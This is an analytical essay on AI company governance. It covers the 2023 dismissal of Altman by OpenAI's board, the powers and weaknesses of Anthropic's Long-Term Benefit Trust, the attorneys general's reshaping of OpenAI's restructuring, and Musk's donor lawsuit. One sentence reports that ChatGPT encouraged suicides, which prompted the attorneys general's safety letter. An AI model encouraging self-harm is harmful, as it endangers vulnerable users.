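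The board may have stayed silent partly because publishing its evidence could have exposed people who still worked under Altman. McCauley said that senior leaders had brought complaints to the directors. But because the directors had chosen to surprise everyone, they needed an explanation ready on the first afternoon. Instead, they let Altman's supporters supply one. McCauley heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

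The board's silence about what happened also makes OpenAI a difficult case for Hwang and Lund's view of purpose as a partial substitute for shareholders, because people can use a mission to judge a dispute only if they know the facts. In November 2023 both sides appealed to the same purpose. The directors called the dismissal the only way to "advance and defend the mission", and the employees accused them of having "undermined our mission". Fried and Reiter cite Hwang and Lund's account of tensions between Altman and several other directors, which suggests that personal conflict also played some part.

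### What could settle the argument

WilmerHale's full report and the evidence the four directors relied on would show whether they had good grounds, but not whether a better explanation would have worked. The best evidence on that is Sutskever, who knew the case against Altman well enough to vote for his removal but still signed the letter once the company seemed likely to collapse. Murati, who reportedly knew of the plan in advance, also signed. If people who had heard the board's reasons still signed, publishing those reasons would probably not have won over everyone else, although it might have reduced the number who signed.

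The terms of Microsoft's offer would also help show whether the board could have persuaded employees to stay. If Microsoft had promised to replace their OpenAI shares, their threat to leave was credible, and it would have been hard for any explanation to persuade them to stay. If it had offered only salaries, many of the 747 who signed may have been bluffing, and a patient board might have kept enough of them. We would learn little from comparing those who signed with those who didn't, because 97 per cent signed.

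Testing Fried and Reiter's reading would require a record of safety decisions before and after November 2023, including any the new board made against Altman's wishes, and the reasons researchers gave for leaving. Campbell's evidence is mixed. She worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience of safety, and if she was right, the board's defeat harmed the mission. But she left at the end of 2024, after OpenAI told her it was dissolving her team, and she had already seen the company shift from research towards commercial products.

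## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, 2023–2026

In June 2023, five months before OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, to guard its mission. Anthropic is a for-profit public benefit corporation whose shares are owned by investors, and it has no parent charity. The Trust appoints most of the company's directors, and the trustees elect their own successors.

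In September 2023, Anthropic explained why it had created the Trust. Customers, employees and suppliers can bargain with a company over how it treats them, but the general public can't, and Anthropic expected AI to affect the public more than most products do, for good or ill. Directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh those effects but answer only to its stockholders, so the Trust gives most of Anthropic's directors someone else to answer to.

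### How the Trust gets its power

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, so it exists to carry out an aim rather than to benefit named people. It shares Anthropic's aim of balancing the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees may therefore weigh the mission against profit, and Fried and Reiter point out that the trustees could choose to favour investors every time.

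The Trust's power comes from a special class of Anthropic shares, called Class T stock. The stock pays no dividends and would receive nothing if Anthropic closed, but it lets the Trust elect certain directors and remove them, apparently at any time and without cause. The Trust held 1,000 of these shares until September 2026, when Anthropic consolidated them into one, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026).

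The Trust's right to elect directors grew in stages. At first the Trust could elect one of five directors. It would gain a second seat in May 2026 or once Anthropic had raised $5 billion, and a third in May 2027 or at $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic reached both sums long before those dates. It later enlarged the board to seven, with four seats for the Trust.

Anthropic's charter guards against a takeover of the board by adding directors, which is how New Hampshire tried to take over Dartmouth College. Anthropic needs the Trust's consent to change the size of the board, unless it is adding seats and the Trust elects at least half of the new directors. If the board grew from seven to nine on those terms, the Trust would still elect at least five of the nine directors.

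A majority was not always enough to make a decision. Under the charter that Fried and Reiter read, some matters listed in an unpublished agreement with investors could require either the consent of a director elected by preferred stockholders or the votes of 61 per cent of the directors. Four of seven directors is 57 per cent, so without that consent the Trust's appointees would have needed a fifth vote. According to loops, Anthropic dropped this rule from the charter in September 2026, although the unpublished agreement may still give the investors' director some special powers.

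### Who the trustees have been

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect new trustees, though Anthropic (2026) said when announcing one appointment that they do so "in consultation with Anthropic".

| Date | Change | Trustees afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic announces Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah (chair), Paul Christiano and Zach Robinson | 5 |
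| December 2023 | Matheny leaves | 4 |
| April 2024 | Christiano leaves | 3 |
| 2025 | Richard Fontaine joins | 4 |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins; Bahl and Robinson leave | 3 |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke joins | 4 |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves | 3 |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs joins | 4 |

The Trust has had at least one empty seat since December 2023. The two founding trustees who knew most about AI safety have left. Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group. Of the current trustees, Shah runs a global health organisation, Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Bernanke is a former chair of the Federal Reserve and Stubbs is an astrophysicist at Harvard.

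Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, wrote before Stubbs joined that the Trust seemed well equipped to think about foreign policy and economic disruption, but less so about losing control of AI. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, still lists AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise. Trustees mainly choose directors, so they may need good judgement about people more than technical knowledge, but they also have to know whether those directors are asking the right questions about a dangerous model.

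The Trust's recruitment process also keeps the pool of candidates small. When choosing new members, the trustees consult the company they are supposed to check, and outsiders have no formal way to propose a name. Anthropic (2026) calls the trustees independent of its managers and investors because they hold no equity. But Cuéllar left the Trust after seven months to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no evidence that he was lenient with the company as a trustee. Still, any trustee who hopes for a similar job has a financial reason to stay on good terms with management. Barring trustees from working for Anthropic for a few years after they leave the Trust would remove that reason.

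### A majority that lasted five weeks

The Trust's early appointees to Anthropic's board included Jay Kreps, a software executive, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. On 14 April 2026 the Trust added Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that Trust appointees now made up a majority of the board. This met Anthropic's 2023 promise of such a majority within four years. The Trust had apparently been entitled to a majority for some time but had been slow to fill its seats.

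Sources differ on who the four directors were. For April, Fried and Reiter name Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, along with Hastings, Kreps and Narasimhan. Writing in October, loops instead counted Chris Liddell, a former White House official, as the Trust's appointee and Amodei as the common stockholders'. The Trust may have changed which seats it filled between those dates. If Fried and Reiter are right, the Trust's majority in April depended on Amodei, one of the managers the board was supposed to oversee.

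Kreps resigned on 22 May, leaving three directors appointed by the Trust and three elected by stockholders. The charter lets the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie if he is on the board and has no conflict of interest. The Trust had not filled the seat by 7 October, so for at least four and a half months its appointees could not have outvoted the other three directors. Anthropic's offering document describes the Trust's directors as a majority of the "authorized" members of the board, which is true even when one of their seats is empty.

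### What trustees learn and what they can change

The Trust has a right to five days' notice of certain major transactions. The examples loops gives are the transfer of a majority of Anthropic's shares and the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model. Neither covers ordinary product launches, for which trustees have depended on the company's own policy. The October 2024 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing catastrophic risks, committed managers to share a decision to deploy a model, and the evidence behind it, with the board and the Trust before going ahead. Anthropic can change that policy, and trustees who rely on managers for information have the same weakness as OpenAI's first board.

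Accounts differ on what the Trust can do with the information. A Wall Street Journal article, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), says the Trust can block important decisions. Fried and Reiter found no general veto in the charter, though they contradict themselves on whether the Trust can veto a change to Anthropic's stated public benefit. Without a veto, trustees who object to a decision must persuade or replace their directors, and five days is little time to do either.

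Anthropic never intended the trustees to run the business. Its offering document denies them any authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Kahn reports that they advise the company's leaders on major decisions, especially about AI's risks and effects on society. The Trust's visible acts have been appointments. Its private advice might have changed a good deal, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is effective or whether managers ignore it.

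Anthropic had promised to pause work on a model that could be dangerous, but in February 2026 it said it would not do so if a competitor had released a comparable or better one. This decision would be a good test of the trustees' influence, because Anthropic had said in 2023 that the Trust could make sure leaders did not put being first to market above everything else. Fried and Reiter mention the change but do not report what the trustees thought of it. A record of the trustees' advice, even one published years later, would be better evidence of their influence than their formal powers are.

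### The investor override

Anthropic also lets a large enough majority of its stockholders change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this a "failsafe" and critics call it a kill switch. The majority required rises as the Trust gains power.

Anthropic did not disclose the threshold in 2023. Press reports have put it at 85 per cent, which would let any group with more than 15 per cent of the votes block the override. Fried and Reiter estimate that each of the seven founders owned slightly less than 2 per cent of the company in early 2026, or just under 14 per cent between them. If every share carried a vote, the founders would have needed only a few allies to protect the Trust. Some large investors hold shares without votes, so the founders' share of the votes may have been larger.

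It is not even clear which document contains the rule. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* examines a copy of the charter obtained from the state of Delaware and identifies a "Transfer Approval Threshold" for amendments affecting the Trust. In the September 2026 version, loops found a way to convert the Trust's special stock into ordinary stock, but only with the Trust's consent, and concluded that the override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* makes the critics' main argument, that while the agreement stays private, no outsider can tell how easily stockholders could overrule the Trust or abolish it.

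John Morley, a Yale law professor, and two lawyers who helped design the Trust defended the override in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). They argued that the override protects stockholders from the trustees' actions, and that raising its threshold over time reflects experience and the need for a firmer commitment as the technology becomes more powerful. They called the Trust "a kind of modest experiment". Anthropic likewise argued that few people get such a structure right on the first try, so someone must be able to correct it.

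Fried and Reiter, who also favour the override, doubt that investors would use it when humanity was actually at risk, partly because investors would fear public criticism or government intervention. But people often disagree about whether a risk is real. Trustees might want to act on a warning sign that investors thought did not justify an expensive delay, and the Trust would matter most in such a dispute. A threshold of 85 per cent would make the override hard to use in that situation, while one of 60 per cent would leave the Trust little more than an adviser. Anthropic could answer much of the criticism by publishing the threshold and the rules for calculating it.

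### What the public offering changed

According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic completed its initial public offering in November 2026 and expected to net about $117 billion from it and a related private sale. The company now has five classes of common stock and offered only Class A for sale, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

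| Class | Main holders | Voting rights | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the founders | 50.1 per cent of general votes, including elections for the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

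Fried and Reiter had expected an offering to dilute the founders' holdings and make it harder for them to obstruct the override. But the Class F share carries 50.1 per cent of the general votes however many Class A shares Anthropic sells, so all the other stockholders together cannot outvote the founders. According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), Anthropic justified this in a filing seen by Reuters by describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

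The power to override the Trust also seems to have changed hands. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the offering document as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. If he is right, public investors who want higher profits cannot remove the trustees on their own. But the founders include the managers whom the Trust is supposed to check, and they would need support only from people who work for them. Almost all of OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board in 2023. Anthropic's employees might be more willing to support their trustees, but the Trust would be safest if the founders and employees were likely to disagree.

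The Trust may become more powerful once the founders leave. Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic at that point, though he thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Once most of the founders have gone and their share has lapsed, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. If the Class T stock also disappeared, directors would still have to follow the public-benefit provisions, but no separate body would choose directors for that purpose.

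Because the Trust elects most of Anthropic's board, Nasdaq currently treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of the exchange's usual rules, including the one requiring an independent nominating and governance committee. KSL reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. As a side effect, an arrangement meant to make the board more independent of management has given a senior manager a formal role in the board's governance.

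### Who could take a trustee to court

According to Morley and his co-authors, the trust agreement can be enforced by Anthropic itself and by groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. Fried and Reiter see this as a minor source of leverage for investors. It would work better against trustees who were too strict with the company than against those who were too lenient. Anthropic's managers have little reason to sue a lenient trustee, and most stockholders would not pay for a lawsuit that might reduce their profits if it succeeded. A group of investors who cared about the mission could try to sue if they met the ownership requirements.

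Trust law generally allows one trustee to sue another, much as directors of a California charity can sue their colleagues. The trustees would be the best-informed plaintiffs, but the trust agreement is unpublished and its terms might affect the outcome. The public has no evident right to sue, even though the Trust exists largely for its benefit.

State attorneys general also have no clear role in overseeing the trustees. They enforce charitable trusts, and Fried and Reiter classify this one as noncharitable. The authority that California's and Delaware's attorneys general have over OpenAI's nonprofit therefore does not obviously extend to Anthropic's trustees. An attorney general could still act against Anthropic for breaking laws that apply to any company, such as consumer protection laws, but that would not correct a trustee who neglected the Trust's purpose.

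Neglect would be difficult to prove in any case, because the trustees' job is to balance the interests of investors and the public. A trustee who sided with investors in every dispute could claim to have considered the public each time and found that profit mattered more. The most likely penalty is that the other three trustees would decline to re-elect them at the end of the year.

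## How two attorneys general reshaped OpenAI, 2024–2025

State attorneys general have much clearer authority over OpenAI than over Anthropic, because a charity controls OpenAI. In 2024 OpenAI set out to end that control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California never sued to stop it, but after a year of negotiation the charity could still appoint the company's directors and halt the release of a dangerous model. It had given up its power to manage the business and its claim to most of the profits if OpenAI became enormously valuable.

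### Why a charity cannot simply sell control

A company's directors can usually sell a subsidiary if the price is good, but a charity's directors hold its assets solely for the charity's purpose, so the sale must also serve that purpose. Since 2020, OpenAI's certificate had defined its purpose as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and controlling a leading AI company was arguably its best way to do that.

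An open letter from Not For Private Gain (2025) in April 2025 compared the nonprofit giving up control of OpenAI to a nuclear-safety charity selling the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works. The signatories thought no price would be high enough, since money could no longer buy as much influence over AI as the nonprofit already had. A board might still find a case for selling. Obsolete's *The end of OpenAI’s nonprofit era*, by a journalist who covered the dispute for a year, suggests that a truly independent charity with $150 billion might do more good by lobbying for binding limits on AI than by controlling one company among several, but OpenAI proposed nothing like this.

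Delaware had a say because OpenAI's founders incorporated it there. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California had a say because OpenAI has its headquarters and charitable assets there, and the state's supervision statute covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets there. In May 2025 OpenAI's lawyers avoided arguing about the extent of California's authority, and by October OpenAI had signed a memorandum that recited the statute.

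California also had a precedent. In the 1990s Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary and then gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations, according to LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. Eyes On OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, wanted the attorneys general to make OpenAI transfer its assets to an independent charity in the same way. When other petitioners made a similar comparison with health charities, OpenAI replied that those cases depended on a statute written for health facilities.

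### The plan and the reversal

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news reports that OpenAI planned to restructure. OpenAI (2024) published the plan on 27 December. A new public benefit corporation would "run and control" the business, while the nonprofit would own shares in the corporation and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI said it needed more capital than it had imagined and that investors wanted ordinary shares. It also complained that its existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission.

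Some of those investors had set deadlines for a restructuring. A funding round led by the Japanese company SoftBank required it by the end of 2025, and an earlier round allowed two years, according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025).

Goldman (2025) reported that more than 30 people, including nine former OpenAI employees, signed the open letter against the plan. The economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton also signed. The signatories pointed out that OpenAI had explained why investors disliked the cap on their profits, but not why removing the cap required ending the nonprofit's control. They also asked what had changed since May 2023, when Altman told Congress that this control kept OpenAI focused on its mission.

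On 5 May 2025 OpenAI reversed the part of the plan they objected to most. OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with both attorneys general. OpenAI still planned to remove the caps on investors' profits. According to Obsolete, SoftBank later approved its remaining $22.5 billion, so at least one large investor could accept some form of nonprofit control.

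OpenAI had reason to flatter the officials reviewing its plans, so its account of why it changed course is not conclusive. But unlike the signatories, who could only write letters, the attorneys general could have asked a court to block the restructuring. The board seems unlikely to have reversed itself without that threat.

Nonprofit control could still have meant very little. In a follow-up letter that month, Not For Private Gain (2025) explained that a shareholder's power to elect directors is much weaker than the power to manage a company, which the nonprofit had held since 2019. If the directors of a public benefit corporation approved a lucrative product that the nonprofit thought harmful, the nonprofit could replace them, but the new directors would have the same legal duty to balance profit against the mission and might approve it too. The letter therefore asked the attorneys general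 to make the company's certificate put the mission first. They eventually required this, but only on matters of safety and security.

### OpenAI's written defence

OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent to California on 15 May, answered a petition that nonprofits and labour leaders had filed on 9 April. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the claim that the company proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control was "just not true". They were right by then, but the petition was written before the reversal, when the published plan said that the new corporation would run and control the business.

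The lawyers were more persuasive when they argued that nobody was taking the nonprofit's charitable property for private use. Its assets were mainly financial interests in the for-profit business, which it had received in 2019 in return for assets priced by an independent valuer. The nonprofit would now exchange those interests for shares. The argument depended on the exchange being fair, and in May OpenAI had not settled the terms.

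OpenAI also argued that restructuring would help the mission. Many potential investors had refused to invest under the existing structure, and if OpenAI ran out of money, companies with no charitable purpose would build AGI instead. This argument for restructuring holds only if humanity is better off with OpenAI in the lead. The open letter had disputed that, citing reports of hurried safety tests and a broken promise to give a fifth of OpenAI's computing power to a safety team.

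In September the two attorneys general wrote to the board after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides. They told the directors that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that they would enforce that requirement. That month Taylor (2025) promised in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the mission would guide safety decisions under the new company's charter.

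### What OpenAI agreed to

The California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI concluded a memorandum on 27 October 2025. Delaware issued its matching statement the next day, and the restructuring took effect. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group. These are the main terms of the restructuring agreements, in which the SSC is the Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee:

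| Term | Who can use it or set it off | Who would know if OpenAI broke it |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them | The Foundation's board | Anyone, since the directors' names are public |
| The Foundation must approve six kinds of major change in writing | OpenAI Group asks and the Foundation's board decides | Both boards; the public might see only the change itself |
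| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Any safety or security decision sets it off | The directors and those who attend their meetings |
| The SSC can require safety measures or halt a release | The SSC | The SSC and managers |
| The SSC's chair, and within a year a second director, sit only on the Foundation's board | The Foundation's board | Anyone |
| Most of OpenAI Group's directors are independent | OpenAI Group's board decides who counts | Anyone can see the names, but not the board's reasons |
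| OpenAI Group publishes OpenAI's Charter and a yearly report on the mission | OpenAI Group | Anyone, if it publishes nothing; few people, if it leaves something out |
| Directors and managers make themselves available to the attorneys general | The attorneys general | The attorneys general |
| The Foundation gives 21 days' notice of certain changes | The Foundation, before it consents | The attorneys general, once they learn of the change |

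Outsiders can check who sits on the boards fairly easily. They can see much less of the safety decisions, which matter more.

### Class N stock

The Foundation has the exclusive power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors through Class N stock, a class of shares that only it holds. It can also remove directors, but so can shareholders by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) identifies the clause in the company's certificate that gives shareholders this power. Obsolete and some other early accounts said that only the Foundation could remove directors.

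At closing, the Foundation owned 26 per cent of OpenAI Group, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors 47 per cent. If every share carried one vote, the other owners would need about nine-tenths of their combined votes to remove a director whom the Foundation supported. On a board of eight, they could remove two directors a year. They could use this power to punish a director who puts the mission first, but the Foundation would choose the replacement, so they couldn't install one who prefers profit.

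OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change the company's mission or governance guidelines, sell the company or its material assets, or issue new Class N shares. It also needs approval to issue most new stock that would carry votes for directors, or to adopt amendments that would single out the Class N holder for worse treatment. These rights last only as long as the Foundation keeps the stock, and under the memorandum, the Foundation's own board decides whether to give it up.

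### The mission-only rule and the SSC

OpenAI Group's directors must balance profit with other interests on most matters, as directors of a public benefit corporation usually do, but on safety and security they may consider only the mission. If testers find a serious flaw in a model a week before launch, the directors cannot consider the revenue shareholders would lose from a delay.

The agreements don't define safety and security, except to include every decision the SSC's members make in that role. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, where a company might profit by opposing a safety law. The rule also leaves room for commercial arguments made on safety grounds. OpenAI has long held that it must stay at the forefront of AI to influence how AI develops. A director who believes this could oppose a delay because it would help a less careful competitor,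 and could sincerely say that shareholders' interests played no part in the decision.

The SSC can require changes to a model or stop its release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The memorandum describes the committee's power both as authority to require safety measures and as "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The difference matters if the committee is slow or poorly informed, because a release has to wait for the committee if OpenAI Group needs its approval, but goes ahead unless the committee objects if it only has a veto.

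A board resolution of 15 September 2024 and a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group should explain how the committee can halt a release. California's attorney general is entitled to the contract and to notice of any material change in the committee's authority. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI had still not published either document by September 2026, so the public does not know exactly how the committee's power to halt a release works.

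The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and its committees. He receives the information its directors regularly receive, plus any other safety information they get. This helps only if managers keep those directors informed, and the board that dismissed Altman in 2023 complained that he had not been candid with it. The Foundation can also ask OpenAI Group for staff and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree. The Foundation could use this right to hire safety experts for the committee, whose members are part-time directors supervising a company with thousands of employees.

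### Two boards with nearly the same members

At closing, all of the Foundation's nine directors except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. The agreements gave OpenAI a year to add a second director who serves only the Foundation, but the other seven directors on a board of nine could still outvote those two.

OpenAI defends the overlap between its nonprofit board and OpenAI Group's board as a way to avoid "fragmented governance", and directors who sit on both do learn more about the company. But they would also be the ones to dismiss OpenAI Group's directors for neglecting the mission, which in most cases would mean dismissing themselves. Anthropic's trustees avoid this problem because they appoint other people. Directors who sit on both OpenAI boards must take yearly training in their separate duties, and OpenAI Group's own chief compliance officer helps provide that training.

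The requirement for an independent majority is weaker than it sounds because, although employees and managers cannot count as independent, OpenAI Group's board decides whether any other relationship might compromise a director's judgement. Obsolete points out that Altman is an employee and that a watchdog project had listed possible conflicts for Taylor, D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi, who run businesses that buy from OpenAI or could benefit from its growth. OpenAI counts all three as independent. Without them, only four of the eight directors would be independent, one short of a majority.

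### Reports, meetings and notices

An ordinary public benefit corporation need only report to its stockholders every two years, but OpenAI Group must publish a report at least once a year demonstrating its progress towards the mission. The memorandum does not specify what the report must cover, so OpenAI could comply without mentioning any decision by the SSC.

OpenAI Group must also keep publishing the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that includes a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain welcomed this requirement but noted that the promise is not in the company's certificate, where it would have been legally binding on the company.

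The attorneys general will receive more information than the public. Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet with the California attorney general's office twice a year, and senior managers every quarter. The Foundation must also give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to OpenAI Group's mission, a material cut in the Class N rights or, in California's version, a move of either headquarters out of the state. An incomplete notice does not count, and the attorney general can hire experts to study a proposal at the Foundation's expense.

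This is unusually good access, since few of the offices Lott and colleagues surveyed had a right to notice even when a charity amended its articles. But an attorney general who disliked a proposal could not veto it, and would have three weeks to persuade OpenAI or go to court.

### What the Foundation received and gave up

The Foundation's 26 per cent stake was worth about $130 billion at closing, which implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company. The Foundation also received a warrant, which lets it acquire more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold. OpenAI has not said how many shares it could acquire this way.

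In return, the nonprofit gave up its right to everything above the caps on investors' returns. Press reports in 2023 had put its ordinary stake in the old company at about 2 per cent, so the new shares are probably worth more than the old rights if OpenAI becomes a very successful business. The right to returns above the caps would matter if it grew far beyond that. Obsolete uses an economist's assumptions about the value of AGI to calculate a company value of $30.9 trillion. Under the caps, the overwhelming majority of that would have gone to the nonprofit. A 26 per cent stake would be worth about $8 trillion, before counting the warrant or any new shares sold to investors.

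The fairness of this exchange therefore depends on how likely an outcome of that size is. Altman argued that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many competitors. Obsolete replied that caps that would never apply cost investors nothing, so investors would have had little reason to want them removed. Zvi Mowshowitz thought a fair exchange would have given the nonprofit more than half of the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal, and California's approval relied on the deal being financially fair to the nonprofit. Outsiders can't check whether it was fair without the terms of the warrant and the old caps.

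Not For Private Gain also described the warrant's reward as depending on a tenfold rise within 15 years, and worried that this would make the Foundation favour speed. OpenAI says the number of extra shares depends on the price when the warrant expires, after 15 years. If so, delaying one model by a few months would probably make little difference to the reward. The Foundation's ordinary shares give it a more immediate interest in the company's growth.

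The nonprofit also lost a safeguard that had no price. Microsoft's earlier licences excluded AGI, but the company now has access to OpenAI's models, including any AGI, until 2032.

### Control preserved, narrowed or only on paper

In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) wrote on the day the recapitalization closed that the nonprofit "remains in control". Jennings stressed that OpenAI had agreed to put safety first. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office had won concessions to keep charitable assets used for their intended purpose.

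Not For Private Gain called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the December plan, but still contrary to OpenAI's mission. Much of its disagreement with OpenAI comes from which earlier arrangement the outcome is compared with. Almost any control was a gain over the December plan, which would have left the nonprofit as a minority shareholder with no special powers. But under the 2019 structure the nonprofit managed the whole business and put the mission first in every decision, so keeping control only over safety and the choice of directors was a loss.

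Other critics thought the control existed only on paper. Robert Weissman, co-president of the campaign group Public Citizen, called it "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). This overlooks November 2023, when the nonprofit's directors dismissed the chief executive, although their failure to keep him out supports Weissman's view that formal power may not be enough. Public Citizen also objected that the structure would protect the company from its own shareholders. Not For Private Gain similarly argued that if the Foundation's directors are loyal mainly to the business, Class N stock mostly protects them from investors such as Microsoft. The directors would then be accountable to neither the public nor the shareholders.

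The overlap between the boards is the best evidence for this view. But the SSC's power may be easier to use than the power to dismiss Altman was. Dismissing him put the whole company at risk and united almost all the staff against the board. A request to delay one model for more testing gives employees far less reason to threaten to leave, and the committee has since made two such requests, according to Kolter's testimony. "Paper control" is therefore too dismissive on safety, though it fits the Foundation's power over directors better.

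Critics also asked why the attorneys general had settled. Obsolete argues that they could have blocked the restructuring but chose not to, and notes that both are elected officials dealing with a very powerful company. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI might leave California if it did not get its way, though Altman said he had assured Bonta that it would not threaten to. The memorandum's first term keeps both headquarters in the state, as far as the mission and the directors' duties allow, and its preamble mentions jobs and tax revenue. These benefits matter to California but have little to do with a charity for all of humanity. Pennsylvania's attorney general similarly mixed local and charitable interests when he stopped the sale of Hershey.

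The attorneys general also had reasonable grounds to settle. A court might have deferred to the board's judgement, and even a victory would have left the old structure in place without the new reports, meetings and notices.

### Who can enforce the agreements

California's attorney general can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The Foundation is the only other party to the memorandum, although many of the promises concern what OpenAI Group will do. If OpenAI Group stopped publishing its reports, for example, the attorney general would probably have to sue the Foundation, which could then use its power over OpenAI Group's directors. The memorandum sets no fines, so a judge would have to choose the remedy.

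Delaware's attorney general made her approval conditional on OpenAI keeping its commitments, and she can also go to court. Both attorneys general can act against the Foundation's directors for breaching their duties as directors of a charity. This power could extend to decisions that no specific term covers, such as leaving a reckless director in place at OpenAI Group.

Nobody else has a clear right to enforce the agreements. Users, employees and the public are not parties to the memorandum. A Foundation director who disagreed with the other directors might try to sue them for breach of duty, as the three trustees did in *Holt*, but the memorandum does not provide for such a suit. In his own lawsuit, Elon Musk continued to challenge the restructuring, which his lawyer said the attorneys general could not "sanitize", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI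 Restructuring* (2025).

Shareholders who own at least 2 per cent of OpenAI Group can sue to enforce its directors' duty to balance profit and the public benefit. The Foundation owns far more than that, so it could sue, but most of its directors would be suing themselves because they also sit on OpenAI Group's board.

The memorandum has no end date, and OpenAI and the attorney general of California can end it only by agreeing in writing. A future attorney general could therefore release OpenAI from every promise in it without asking a court or telling the public beforehand.

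## Elon Musk's lawsuit and whether a donor can enforce a mission, 2024–2026

Elon Musk sued OpenAI in federal court in California on 5 August 2024, two months before Delaware's attorney general opened her review of the organisation. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had used his donations to build a charity and then turned it into a business for their own profit. Most donors have no standing to bring such a claim. The judge let his case proceed, and it reached a jury in spring 2026, but he lost because he had sued too late.

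### Musk's gifts and the promise he relied on

Musk co-founded OpenAI, co-chaired it with Altman and gave it about $38 million, according to the undisputed facts in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. The total included quarterly payments of $5 million in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office space. He kept paying for the offices until September 2020, more than two years after he left the board.

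Musk said he had given money on the terms that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and would be open source, meaning others could freely use its technology. No signed agreement contains these terms, so he relied mainly on emails. In September 2017, while the founders were arguing about how to raise more money, he told the others to start their own company or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

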